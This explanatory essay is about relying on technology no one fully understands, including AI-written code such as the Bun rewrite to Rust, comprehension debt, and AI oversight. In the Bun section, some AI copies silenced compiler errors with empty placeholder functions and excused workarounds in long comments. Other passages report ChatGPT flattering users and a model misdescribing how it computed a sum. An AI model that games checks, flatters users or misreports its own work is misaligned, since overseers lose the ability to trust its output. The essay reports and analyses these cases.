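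In one experiment, students in France worked with a wheel that had four spokes and a weight on each. They had to position the weights so that the wheel would roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. Each weight could go in 12 positions, so there were 12⁴, or 20,736, possible arrangements.

The wheel turned more easily with its weights near the hub, as a spinning skater turns faster with her arms pulled in. But it started faster with the top and right-hand weights farther out, because their weight helped tip it forward. The fastest wheel therefore had to be a compromise between the two.

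The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and saw the wheel's speed after every one. The next student received the last two arrangements and their speeds. After the five attempts, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 meters an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the time the wheel took to roll a meter from about 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible wheel would have taken about 23. But the average test score hardly changed, from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47. Random guessing among the three answers ("wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference") would have scored 3.33 on average.

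In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a short written theory of what made the wheel go faster. Speeds rose at about the same rate as before, and test scores again changed little. Of the 56 people who received a theory, 15 read only that the weights should be near the hub, and 17 read only that the wheel should be unbalanced in the right direction. Six received both ideas, and the other 18 received irrelevant theories.

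People who received one correct idea understood that idea better and the other one worse. Those who had read about keeping weights near the hub mostly built balanced wheels, so they rarely saw how an unbalanced one behaved. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same gap in their test answers. An incomplete theory therefore seems to have limited what people learned because it led them to try a narrower range of wheels.

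### Whether the test missed what people knew

A group in Lyon led by François Osiurak objected that "no difference" was never the right answer on the test. People who assumed each answer would be right about equally often might have chosen it for a third of the questions. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group repeated the experiment with longer tests that left this option out. This time, people's understanding did improve along with the wheels.

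The extra option would have lowered scores in every generation, so it does not directly explain why they did not rise. But it could have added enough wrong answers to hide a small improvement, and ten questions were too few to measure one precisely.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, tried again with 90 people in Gothenburg. They scored the written theories as well as the tests. Chains with faster wheels tended to have better theories, but speed had no clear relationship with test scores. They argued that the test was flawed because people had practiced building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them. A person can be good at building wheels without being able to compare the pictures.

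The better theories also don't prove that understanding made the wheels faster. Participants in Gothenburg received the previous person's theory, so some may have written a good one by copying it. People can also write a better theory because they have just seen a faster wheel, so the theory may not have helped them build it.

Both sides in this dispute agree that the students used some reasoning when they moved the weights. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the critic Olivier Morin said that imperfect understanding is still understanding, and that the students had avoided arrangements that were bad in every way. Derex and his colleagues claim only that a technology can improve more than its users' understanding of it, which is plausible on this evidence. How far the students' understanding stayed the same depends on which test one trusts.

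The task also made learning by trial and error unusually easy. Students learned the wheel's speed within half a minute, and a bad wheel hurt nobody. Surgeons in 1846 could tell about as quickly whether ether prevented pain, but not whether it would harm one patient in ten thousand.

### Borrowing an explanation from the future

Intellectual debt is relying on what works before knowing why. One of Zittrain's examples is modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake. According to its package leaflet, the way it promotes wakefulness "is unknown". Chemists often find drugs by trying many substances on animals and then testing the promising ones in people. A drug can pass every test without anyone finding out how it works.

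Zittrain does not object in general to using things without knowing why they work, and says that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for lack of an explanation. He worries about what happens as these gaps in understanding accumulate. People who don't know why something works can't easily predict how it will behave in unusual situations. They may also lose interest in finding out, especially if companies are satisfied with answers that sell. Two things that each work well alone may also do harm together. He worries most about machine learning, which he thinks will spread unexplained answers to many other fields.

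Technical debt usually belongs to whoever runs the software, and they can decide to fix it. But intellectual debt can build up between things that belong to different people, so it may be nobody's job to check how those things interact.

His most memorable example is a book about flies. In 2011 one Amazon seller was offering a used copy for over $1.7 million, and another for $2.1 million. Each day the first seller set its price at 99.83 percent of the second's, and the second set its price at 127.059 percent of the first's. Together, these rules raised both prices by about 27 percent a day:

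0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, a $100 book would pass $1.7 million in 41 days.

This is an odd example of intellectual debt, because each seller presumably knew its own rule and why it made sense. Well-understood parts can therefore combine badly too, as AWS's programs did. The example also shows how an explanation helps, since anyone who knew both rules could have predicted the result by multiplying two numbers before listing the book. Someone who knew only that each rule had worked well with other sellers would have had to try them together to find out.

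### What trials and long use leave out

A well-run trial can show that a drug works better than a placebo even if no one knows how it works. Patients receive one or the other at random, so a large enough difference between the groups is unlikely to have another cause. But the result is most reliable for people like those in the trial, taking similar doses for a similar time. Without knowing how the drug works, it is hard to know which differences between patients matter.

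Researchers are unsure whether anesthesia harms young children's developing brains. A surgeon can see immediately that a baby is unconscious, but any harm to the brain might not appear until the child goes to school, so past success at preventing pain doesn't settle the question. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* reports that studies conflict over whether anesthetics damage nerve cells or protect them, and that researchers don't know which molecular targets are responsible.

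Trials also miss rare harms. Suppose that 3,000 people take a new drug in a trial.

| How often the drug causes a certain harm | Chance of at least one case in the trial |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 people | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 people | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 people | 3% |

Even if one case appears, doctors may put it down to bad luck. Long use involves far more patients, but someone still has to notice what their cases have in common. *Ether in the developing world* describes ether as having been safe and effective for over a hundred years, which is fair for most patients. In 1960, however, doctors in Melbourne reported on a young man with a broken leg who feared the anesthetic more than the surgery, because ten of his relatives had died after receiving ether. His family had an inherited condition, now called malignant hyperthermia, in which certain anesthetics make the muscles overheat the body.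 The pattern was visible only across the family, because individual doctors had seen only single deaths.

Researchers later traced the condition to a fault in how muscle cells release calcium. Doctors can now test relatives, choose safer anesthetics and treat an attack with a drug that reduces calcium release. They can do this without knowing why anesthetics cause unconsciousness, because a drug's harm may have a different explanation from its benefit.

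Drug combinations are harder to test than single drugs because there are so many. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Twenty make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Zittrain notes that people often discover bad interactions only after a drug is on the market. If doctors know that two drugs both slow breathing, they can be careful with that pair before anyone is hurt, even if they know nothing else about how the drugs work.

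A partial explanation can also give the wrong prediction. The anesthetic gases halothane and isoflurane both act on a protein called the TASK channel, and mice without it need more of either gas. Half the usual dose of each, given together, works about as well as a full dose of either. Yet the two gases compete at the channel, which might lead one to expect a mixture to work less well than the two doses added together. Kale and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that anesthetics have more than one target. An anesthesiologist who wants to mix the two gases can rely on the measured doses without knowing which theory is right.

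## Code written by AI systems

Programmers can rely on tests of code that nobody has read, just as doctors rely on trials of drugs that nobody can explain. Such code used to be rare in large programs, because a person had to write it and usually learned how it worked in the process. AI systems can now write code much faster than people can read it.

### Moving Bun to Rust in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for building and running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a year in a language called Zig, and by 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI to rewrite it in another language, Rust, in 11 days that May. He is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which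 bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude.

Sumner wanted to change languages because of Bun's memory bugs. In Zig, programmers must write the code that releases memory when a program has finished with it. If they forget to release some, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release the same memory twice, the program may crash. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would need a year to rewrite it by hand. They could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time, so he would never have attempted it.

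The work went through four main stages.

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Claude also worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data.
2. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude translated all 1,448. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections.
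3. None of this code worked yet. Copies of Claude fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, one part of the program at a time.
4. They then ran Bun's tests and fixed whatever failed. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once, in about 50 automated loops of writing, reviewing and correcting code. The reviewing copies saw each change without the reasoning behind it and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. The compiler had accepted code that passed a piece of memory to another library for later use and then released it immediately, and one of the reviewing copies found the mistake.

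Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output. When a mistake recurred, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, some copies of Claude got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty placeholders. They also wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify. The model use cost about $165,000 at list prices.

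### Mistakes that got past the tests

Bun's tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run the same tests on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks, and he says he skipped or deleted no tests. The Rust version passed them all, which is strong evidence that it behaved like the Zig version in the situations they covered. Like IBM's tests of COBOL translations, these tests could not show that the two versions agreed in other situations, or that the old behavior was right.

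By July, Sumner knew of 19 things the rewrite had broken, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, programmers often insert a check that some condition holds, and the check may contain an instruction. Zig carries out that instruction in every version of the program. The Rust check that Claude used is left out of the version users receive, along with any instruction inside it. One missing instruction made Bun's automatic page updates fail in some projects, although they worked in the developers' own builds. In another case, Claude had left a temporary value in the code that reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached that limit.

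The rewrite added just over a million lines. Sumner read the guide, checked that the reviewing copies were catching real differences, and compared "a lot" of the Rust code with the Zig by hand, but doesn't say how much. To read every line within the 11 days, he would have needed to read about one a second, day and night.

He argues that his team can still maintain Bun because the Rust follows the Zig so closely that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new. If so, the team has kept what Peter Naur called the theory of the program. His argument is plausible for a close translation, though most of the 19 faults arose where similar-looking code was misleading. It would not apply to a program that AI had written from scratch.

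Early reports from users were good. The database company Prisma told Sumner that the Rust version had solved its problems with memory leaks and lost connections. Claude Code had used it since June 17, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a 10 percent faster start on Linux. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed that Claude Code used the Rust version by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy. But Sumner chose which users to quote, and a few weeks of use may not reveal rare faults. According to Willison, the new version was still available only as a preview as of July 19.

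### A company that doubled its output

Sumner had a finished program to copy and a large set of tests for it, but programmers who ask AI for a new feature usually have neither. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this more ordinary work at a medium-sized software company, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

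| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

AI probably caused only part of the increase. He et al. compared developers who took up AI with coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI raised a developer's output by about 46 percent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. In codebases begun before 2022, however, the estimated gain from starting to use AI was only about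 12 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI seems to have helped least with older code, which people find hardest to change.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. For every 100 earlier pull requests, there were 310 later ones. At the review rates in the table, about 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310.

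The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that the measure could miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. It also does not show whether anyone at the company could explain the code.

People did not single out AI's code for less review. Among changes by the same developer in the same month, those labeled as AI's work were about as likely as others to get a human review, and drew about 9 percent more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations with AI projects, found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for who contributed the pull requests, so a few prolific contributors may have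 produced it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the existing code got approval faster than core members did, although they presumably knew less about the code.

It is hard to say how much of the world's new code comes from AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labeled as AI's work rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent, but the company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and wanted them to use the tools heavily. *Comprehension Audits* found traces of AI in only 17 percent of pull requests by the end of its study period, and would have missed any AI code that left no trace. These percentages also don't show how much people contributed, since a pull request may get the same label whether the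 developer planned every step and checked the result or accepted the AI's first answer.

### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between the code an organization runs and the code its people understand. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits the term to Jason Gorman, who argued that teams build up this debt when they produce code faster than they can understand it. They later have to work out what the code does before they can safely change it.

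In March 2026, the software engineer Addy Osmani argued in *Comprehension Debt* that comprehension debt is harder to notice than technical debt, because the code can look tidy and pass its tests while fewer and fewer people know how it works. Code review used to spread that knowledge through a team. Senior engineers could review code faster than junior ones could write it, but AI has reversed this.

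Osmani treats "cognitive debt", a term used by the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey, as another name for the same thing. Osmani retells her story of a student team that, in its seventh week, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Their code was messy, but the main trouble was that none of them could explain why they had made particular design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Naur's Group B had the same difficulty with a compiler that other people had written, whereas these students had lost track of their own project within weeks.

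A team doesn't need to understand every line equally well, so Ahmad measures comprehension debt against what the team needs to know to maintain and change its program. By that standard, a company might safely ignore how a script draws one chart for a meeting, but not how its code decides who may log in. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) similarly points out that people can use AI heavily and have little comprehension debt if they check and explain its work, while a single critical part that nobody understands can create a lot.

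### Testing programmers on their own code

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on AI and programmers' understanding. The participants were 52 mostly junior software engineers learning Trio, a Python programming library that none of them knew. They had up to 35 minutes to write two features with it. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant that would write the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

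The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary, though a chart on the same page puts the second figure at about 65. The gap of 17 percentage points means the AI group's average was about a quarter lower, not "17% lower" as many accounts say. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

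The researchers also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
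| Began by asking questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

People who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI. But these groups were tiny, and nobody assigned people to them, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

Participants were told to work as fast as they could with a library they had never used, and the study measured what they remembered a few minutes later. It did not test whether they could maintain a program months later. sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read* also notes that participants with one to three years of Python experience were much faster with AI and did not score significantly worse. The assistant used GPT-4o, which was already old when the study appeared. A newer model might give better explanations, but people might also have less reason to ask for them.

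In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Qiao, Shihab and colleagues at Oregon State University tested 15 graduate students on a program they had not seen before, a sports website with 3,818 lines of code. The students had 30 minutes to add one feature without AI, then another 30 to add a similar one with GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. After each task, they answered questions about the program.

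With Copilot, the students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automatic tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48 percent on the comprehension questions with Copilot and 52 percent without, a difference too small to be meaningful in a group of 15. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so practice may explain part of the improvement on the tests. Practice should have raised the comprehension scores too, but they did not rise. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, then scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. Students who understood more went back 4.7 times as often as the rest to inspect code they had just added, though this doesn't prove that inspecting it improved their understanding.

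Ahmad's evidence is less direct. He analyzed 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden, who spent eight weeks building apps in teams. Some students described using code they did not understand, getting suggestions that did not fit the rest of their app, or relying on AI so much that they stopped working things out. Others could not tell when the AI was wrong. But students also used it to explain code, and one rewrote its suggestions until they made sense before using them. The diaries show how comprehension debt can build up, but they are self-reports, and Ahmad had no comparison group working without AI.

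An older experiment, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no loss. Beginners who had practiced with an AI code generator did about as well as those who had practiced without one when both groups later had to work without it. They did slightly better a week later, but that difference was not statistically significant. Together, these studies make it likely that people who let AI do all the work learn less about the result. They do not establish that using AI always has this effect, or how much the effect matters to a company's software.

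### Whether programmers need to read the code

Programmers have always depended on code they did not understand, such as operating systems and databases. They could treat AI's code the same way, as a module with a clear interface and good tests. If someone later had to change it, AI could explain it in minutes. On this view, comprehension debt is quick to clear, and a team that studies all its code in advance wastes time on parts that nobody will ever change.

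The history of software supports the first step of this argument, but a widely used library usually has a maintainer who knows it and many users who report its faults. If a company's AI wrote a module last week and no employee has read it, the module has neither, so the company would have to get the same protection from explanations and tests.

Explanations seem to help those who ask for them. In a survey of practitioners, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 78.1 percent said they used AI to explain code. But 64.2 percent named reduced understanding of AI's code as a problem, so the availability of explanations had not removed that problem. Ten of the 15 students at Oregon State said Copilot had not helped them understand the program, mostly because they had used it to write the code. Explanations also can't recover a reason that nobody recorded, such as the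 one behind the pension rule for department 47. Teams can reduce that problem by keeping documents like Sumner's guide, which recorded many of the choices behind the Rust code.

Bun is good evidence that tests can replace much of the need to read code. They let one engineer replace a program in 11 days with few known faults, which no one could have done by reading alone. But they worked so well because people had already decided what Bun should do and built up a huge collection of checks. For a new feature, someone still has to decide what to test. Osmani gives the example of an item on a screen that turns invisible when a user drags it. Nobody writes a test for that, because nobody imagines it happening. An AI may also change a program's behavior and then rewrite hundreds of tests to match. Someone who understands the program then has to judge whether those changes were right.

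A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones nobody thought to test. But it proves only the property someone wrote down, and it holds only on machines that meet its assumptions, as with the encryption library HACL*. For code with a precise purpose, such as encryption, proofs may well become a better safeguard than reading the code. It is much harder to write down everything a benefits agency or an online shop wants from its software.

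In an experiment that He and colleagues cite, developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. This suggests that code written with AI need not be harder to read. But the developers were new to the code in both cases, so the experiment did not test whether the original programmers understood their own code less when they used AI.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it. But he argues that engineers are paid to deliver working software, not to learn about it, and that faster work may teach them more overall. If engineers learned 75 percent as much from each task but completed 46 percent more tasks, the increase estimated by He and colleagues, they would learn about 10 percent more in total (0.75 × 1.46 ≈ 1.10). They would also produce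 46 percent more code, however, so they would understand a smaller share of it.

Goedecke suggests that engineers may eventually need to spend a fifth of their time studying their own programs, much as doctors take courses. If output fell in proportion, a 46 percent gain would shrink to about 17 percent.

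## Whether AI continues the trend or breaks it

Programmers who set aside time to study AI's code would be adapting to a new technology, much as factory owners once adapted to electricity. Some writers expect people to manage AI this way, by gradually learning to use and control something they don't fully understand. Others think AI removes something that made earlier technologies manageable. AI may also help people understand their existing systems better.

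### Controlling AI without following every step

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, however much they change society. They argue that AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory improves it, and that organizations will take decades to reorganize around it. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam power with electricity. The large gains came some 40 years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

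Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control a system without following every step of its reasoning. An organization can audit the system before using it, watch for unusual behavior, limit what it has access to, and make its actions reversible. Automated trading probably contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed. The response included circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision an AI system makes, because they expect that person to start approving decisions without checking them, or to lose out to a less careful competitor.

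Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI's effects will be predictable. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they acknowledge that the rise of AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They want governments to prepare for harms that nobody predicted. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they prefer many separate defenses to a single attempt to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

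In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens agrees that jobs will probably change slowly, but thinks AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

### Institutions that needed people

Zittrain's account of machine learning gives one reason to doubt that audits will be enough. Google's engineers know how they built Inception, a system that identifies objects in pictures, but according to Zittrain they don't know how it gets a particular picture right. MIT students altered a photo of a cat too slightly for people to notice, and Inception identified it as guacamole with complete confidence. An auditor who had tested the system on thousands of ordinary photos would have had no reason to expect this mistake. Zittrain thinks people will go on to build systems that only other AI systems can predict. If an insurer's AI changed the price of home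 insurance by the minute, for example, customers might need AI of their own to deal with it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry more about what happens when institutions stop needing human work (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its policies, and soldiers, who may refuse an order. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and AI could reduce every government's dependence on its citizens in the same way.

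Earlier machines replaced people only at narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both, and they expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge. A state that paid benefits with a COBOL program had to employ people who could change it, so it had a practical reason to preserve some understanding of the program. If AI did the maintenance, the state could lose both the people and the reason to replace them.

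This is an argument about what could happen, not a measured trend. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of US income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will improve without interruption. If progress stopped before AI could do most jobs, institutions would still need people. Narayanan and Kapoor's view also depends on an assumption. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says that their framework holds unless some future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes the effects of AI very different from those of the past.

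### Cheaper reading and explaining

AI seems most likely to make systems easier to understand when they would take people too long to check. An investor would have needed about 63 years to read the 3,787,800 pages behind Haldane's CDO-squared. A hundred copies of a language model, each reading one page a second, would finish in under eleven hours. They could also find which mortgages appeared more than once.

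AI could also help one person follow the work of several specialists, or work out what a retired programmer's code does, as Anthropic claims it can for COBOL. Narayanan is more cautious about science. He predicts new tools and jobs for extracting human understanding from solutions AI has found, because he regards understanding as part of the purpose of science. On his account, this will take deliberate work, which people who only want the answer may skip.

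Programmers already use AI to understand code. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe recorded sessions between programmers and AI agents in which 19 percent of requests were about understanding existing code and 13 percent were about generating new code. The programmers volunteered to be recorded, so they may not be typical. The figures also don't show whether the explanations were correct or whether the programmers remembered them.

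### Weights that nobody chose

A programmer can read code written by AI line by line, like any other code. The behavior of the AI model that wrote it, however, comes from weights, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and no programmer chose them. Engineers decide how to arrange the network, which examples to train it on and how to measure its errors. An optimization procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

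Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. For an input of 2 the right answer is 6, and the measure of error is (2w − 6)². Each step of training changes the weight by this rule:

new w = w − 0.05 × (slope of the error at w)

The slope is 4(2w − 6). If w starts at 1, the model outputs 2 and the slope is −16, so the rule raises w to 1.8. The next step raises it to 2.28, and further steps bring it close to 3.

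Anyone can see that this model has learned to multiply by three. But a large language model has billions of weights, and training adjusts them together over an enormous number of examples. Each weight has its value because that value, in combination with all the others, reduced the error. The engineers can explain the training, but they never knew how the model would reach a particular answer, so an investigator can't learn this from their notes or memories.

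| | Old program | Drug with an unknown mechanism | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who once knew how it worked | Its programmers | Nobody | Nobody, though engineers know how they trained it |
| What investigators can examine | Code, documents and former employees | The whole drug, but only part of what it does in the body | Every weight, if the company gives them access |
| How they can get an explanation | Work out again what the programmers knew | Discover it through research | Discover it through research |

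A trained model is easier to experiment on than a patient. Researchers can give it the same input a thousand times, change one part and see what happens, without hurting anyone. But aspirin stayed the same during the seventy years it took to explain how it works, while companies replace their models often. Researchers may finish explaining a model after people have stopped using it, although some of what they learn may apply to the next one.

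### Whether someone still understands each part

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software the team can take responsibility for. AI has greatly sped up the coding. They argue that engineers still need to understand the program deeply for the other two jobs, and that today's AI is so unreliable that a team shipping important code it did not understand would risk its survival.

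That gives companies a good reason to keep understanding their code, but it doesn't show that they do. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output rose. Developers may still have understood the unreviewed changes they submitted, but companies can no longer count on that when AI wrote the code. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work one of the most critical gaps in the evidence.

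Nobody can explain a trained model inside a program the way its programmers could explain the rest of the code. Some institutions have so far mostly avoided such models. In earlier work, Narayanan, Kapoor and others listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods that people can interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because a model that is hard to understand is also hard to test for every situation in which it will be used. The list supports their view that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are serious, but it doesn't cover the agents that companies now use to write software.

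### Whether people have time to learn the system

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines of code but only 30 percent more releases. They conclude that human decisions and checks still limit how fast software reaches users. This fits Meir Lehman's observation that a team can absorb only so much new material per release.

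The same figures can support the opposite worry. If developers wrote eight times as much code for 1.3 times as many releases, they wrote about six times as much for each release (8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 6.2). Anyone who wanted to understand a release might have much more to read. The increase is probably smaller, because programmers throw away a lot of what AI writes. In the recorded sessions, only 44 percent of the agents' code ended up in the changes that programmers saved.

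Whether companies will give people time to catch up depends on whether caution is good for business. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved faster, lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety helped cause these failures. But car crashes are easy to see, and regulators can respond by revoking a license. A company whose programmers understand less of its code each year may show no outward sign of it for a long time, so competitors and regulators have less to react to.

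People may also put less effort into learning. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and firms to invest less in skills they think AI will soon take over, even before it can do the work. Fewer people would then be able to check the AI's work, which would make it harder to stop relying on AI.

Narayanan speculates that if code becomes cheap to produce, software could be made for a single person or team instead of billions of users. Each program might then be small enough to understand, but fewer people would use it and find its faults.

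### Whether people can explain a failure afterwards

People can often find the cause of an AI failure without understanding the model's weights. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the tool was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly "predicting" sepsis from a doctor's decision to treat it. An investigator could find this mistake by checking which data the tool used.

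OpenAI gave a similar explanation in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. The company withdrew the update within days. It said that several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably combined to weaken an existing check on flattery. This was enough to undo the damage, but OpenAI was investigating itself, and it explained a general tendency rather than any particular reply.

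Explaining how a model reached one answer is much harder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the calculations inside one of the company's models. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of calculations estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers wrote that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

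This result is mixed news for anyone who hopes AI will explain itself. The researchers discovered something nobody had known, but the model's own explanation was wrong, and only the tracing revealed the error. Knowing which change in training caused a model to flatter people may be enough for an engineer who wants to stop it, but a judge who asks why a bank's model refused a particular customer needs an explanation of that decision, which is harder to produce.

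### Getting understanding back without the same AI

Kulveit and colleagues warn that officials may need even more AI to review an AI system's decisions. A second AI system is a useful check only if it is likely to make different mistakes from the first. Two models trained on much the same data may miss the same fault, just as Toyota's suppliers shared a weakness because they all depended on one chip factory.

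People can use AI to find an explanation without relying on it to confirm that the explanation is true. A lawyer can read a court settlement that AI found, and a programmer can fix a bug that AI found and see whether the program works. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones, and proving mathematically that important code meets its specification. These methods work less well for determining why a large program has its overall structure, or whether an explanation leaves something out.

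AI can improve without becoming safe to leave unchecked. Narayanan and his colleagues measured how reliable AI agents were, including whether they gave consistent results and detected their own failures. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for work they haven't mastered and so never learn to judge the results. He recommends learning to do a task before handing it to AI.

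That takes time and money, which competitors may not spend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments could require AI's work in law and science to be understandable to people, but they expect companies to get around rules that cost them a lot. Zittrain proposes that companies deposit widely used algorithms and data where academics can study them. He also wants a public record of where society relies on answers it can't explain, so researchers can start with the most dangerous. Neither measure produces an explanation by itself, but outsiders need access to a model to look for one.

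### Results that would count against each view

The first view is hard to refute as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor say many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and a technology as disruptive as electricity would still be "normal" in their sense. More specific claims are easier to test.

| | Against continuity | Against a break | Against AI restoring understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone understands each part | Many firms run critical code that none of their staff can explain | Staff at firms that use AI heavily can explain critical code as well as staff could before | People who studied an old system with AI can explain it no better than people who studied it without |
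| People have time to learn | Institutions hand over important work before they have learned to check it | Firms that slow down to understand their code do as well as their rivals | Newcomers take as long as ever to learn a system |
| People can explain failures | Serious failures recur because investigators with full access cannot explain them | Investigators usually explain failures well enough to prevent similar ones | Investigators who use AI find causes no faster or more accurately |
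| People can regain understanding independently | Auditors can check important systems only by trusting the AI they are auditing | Independent audits work at a price firms will pay | AI's explanations often fail when people check them in other ways |

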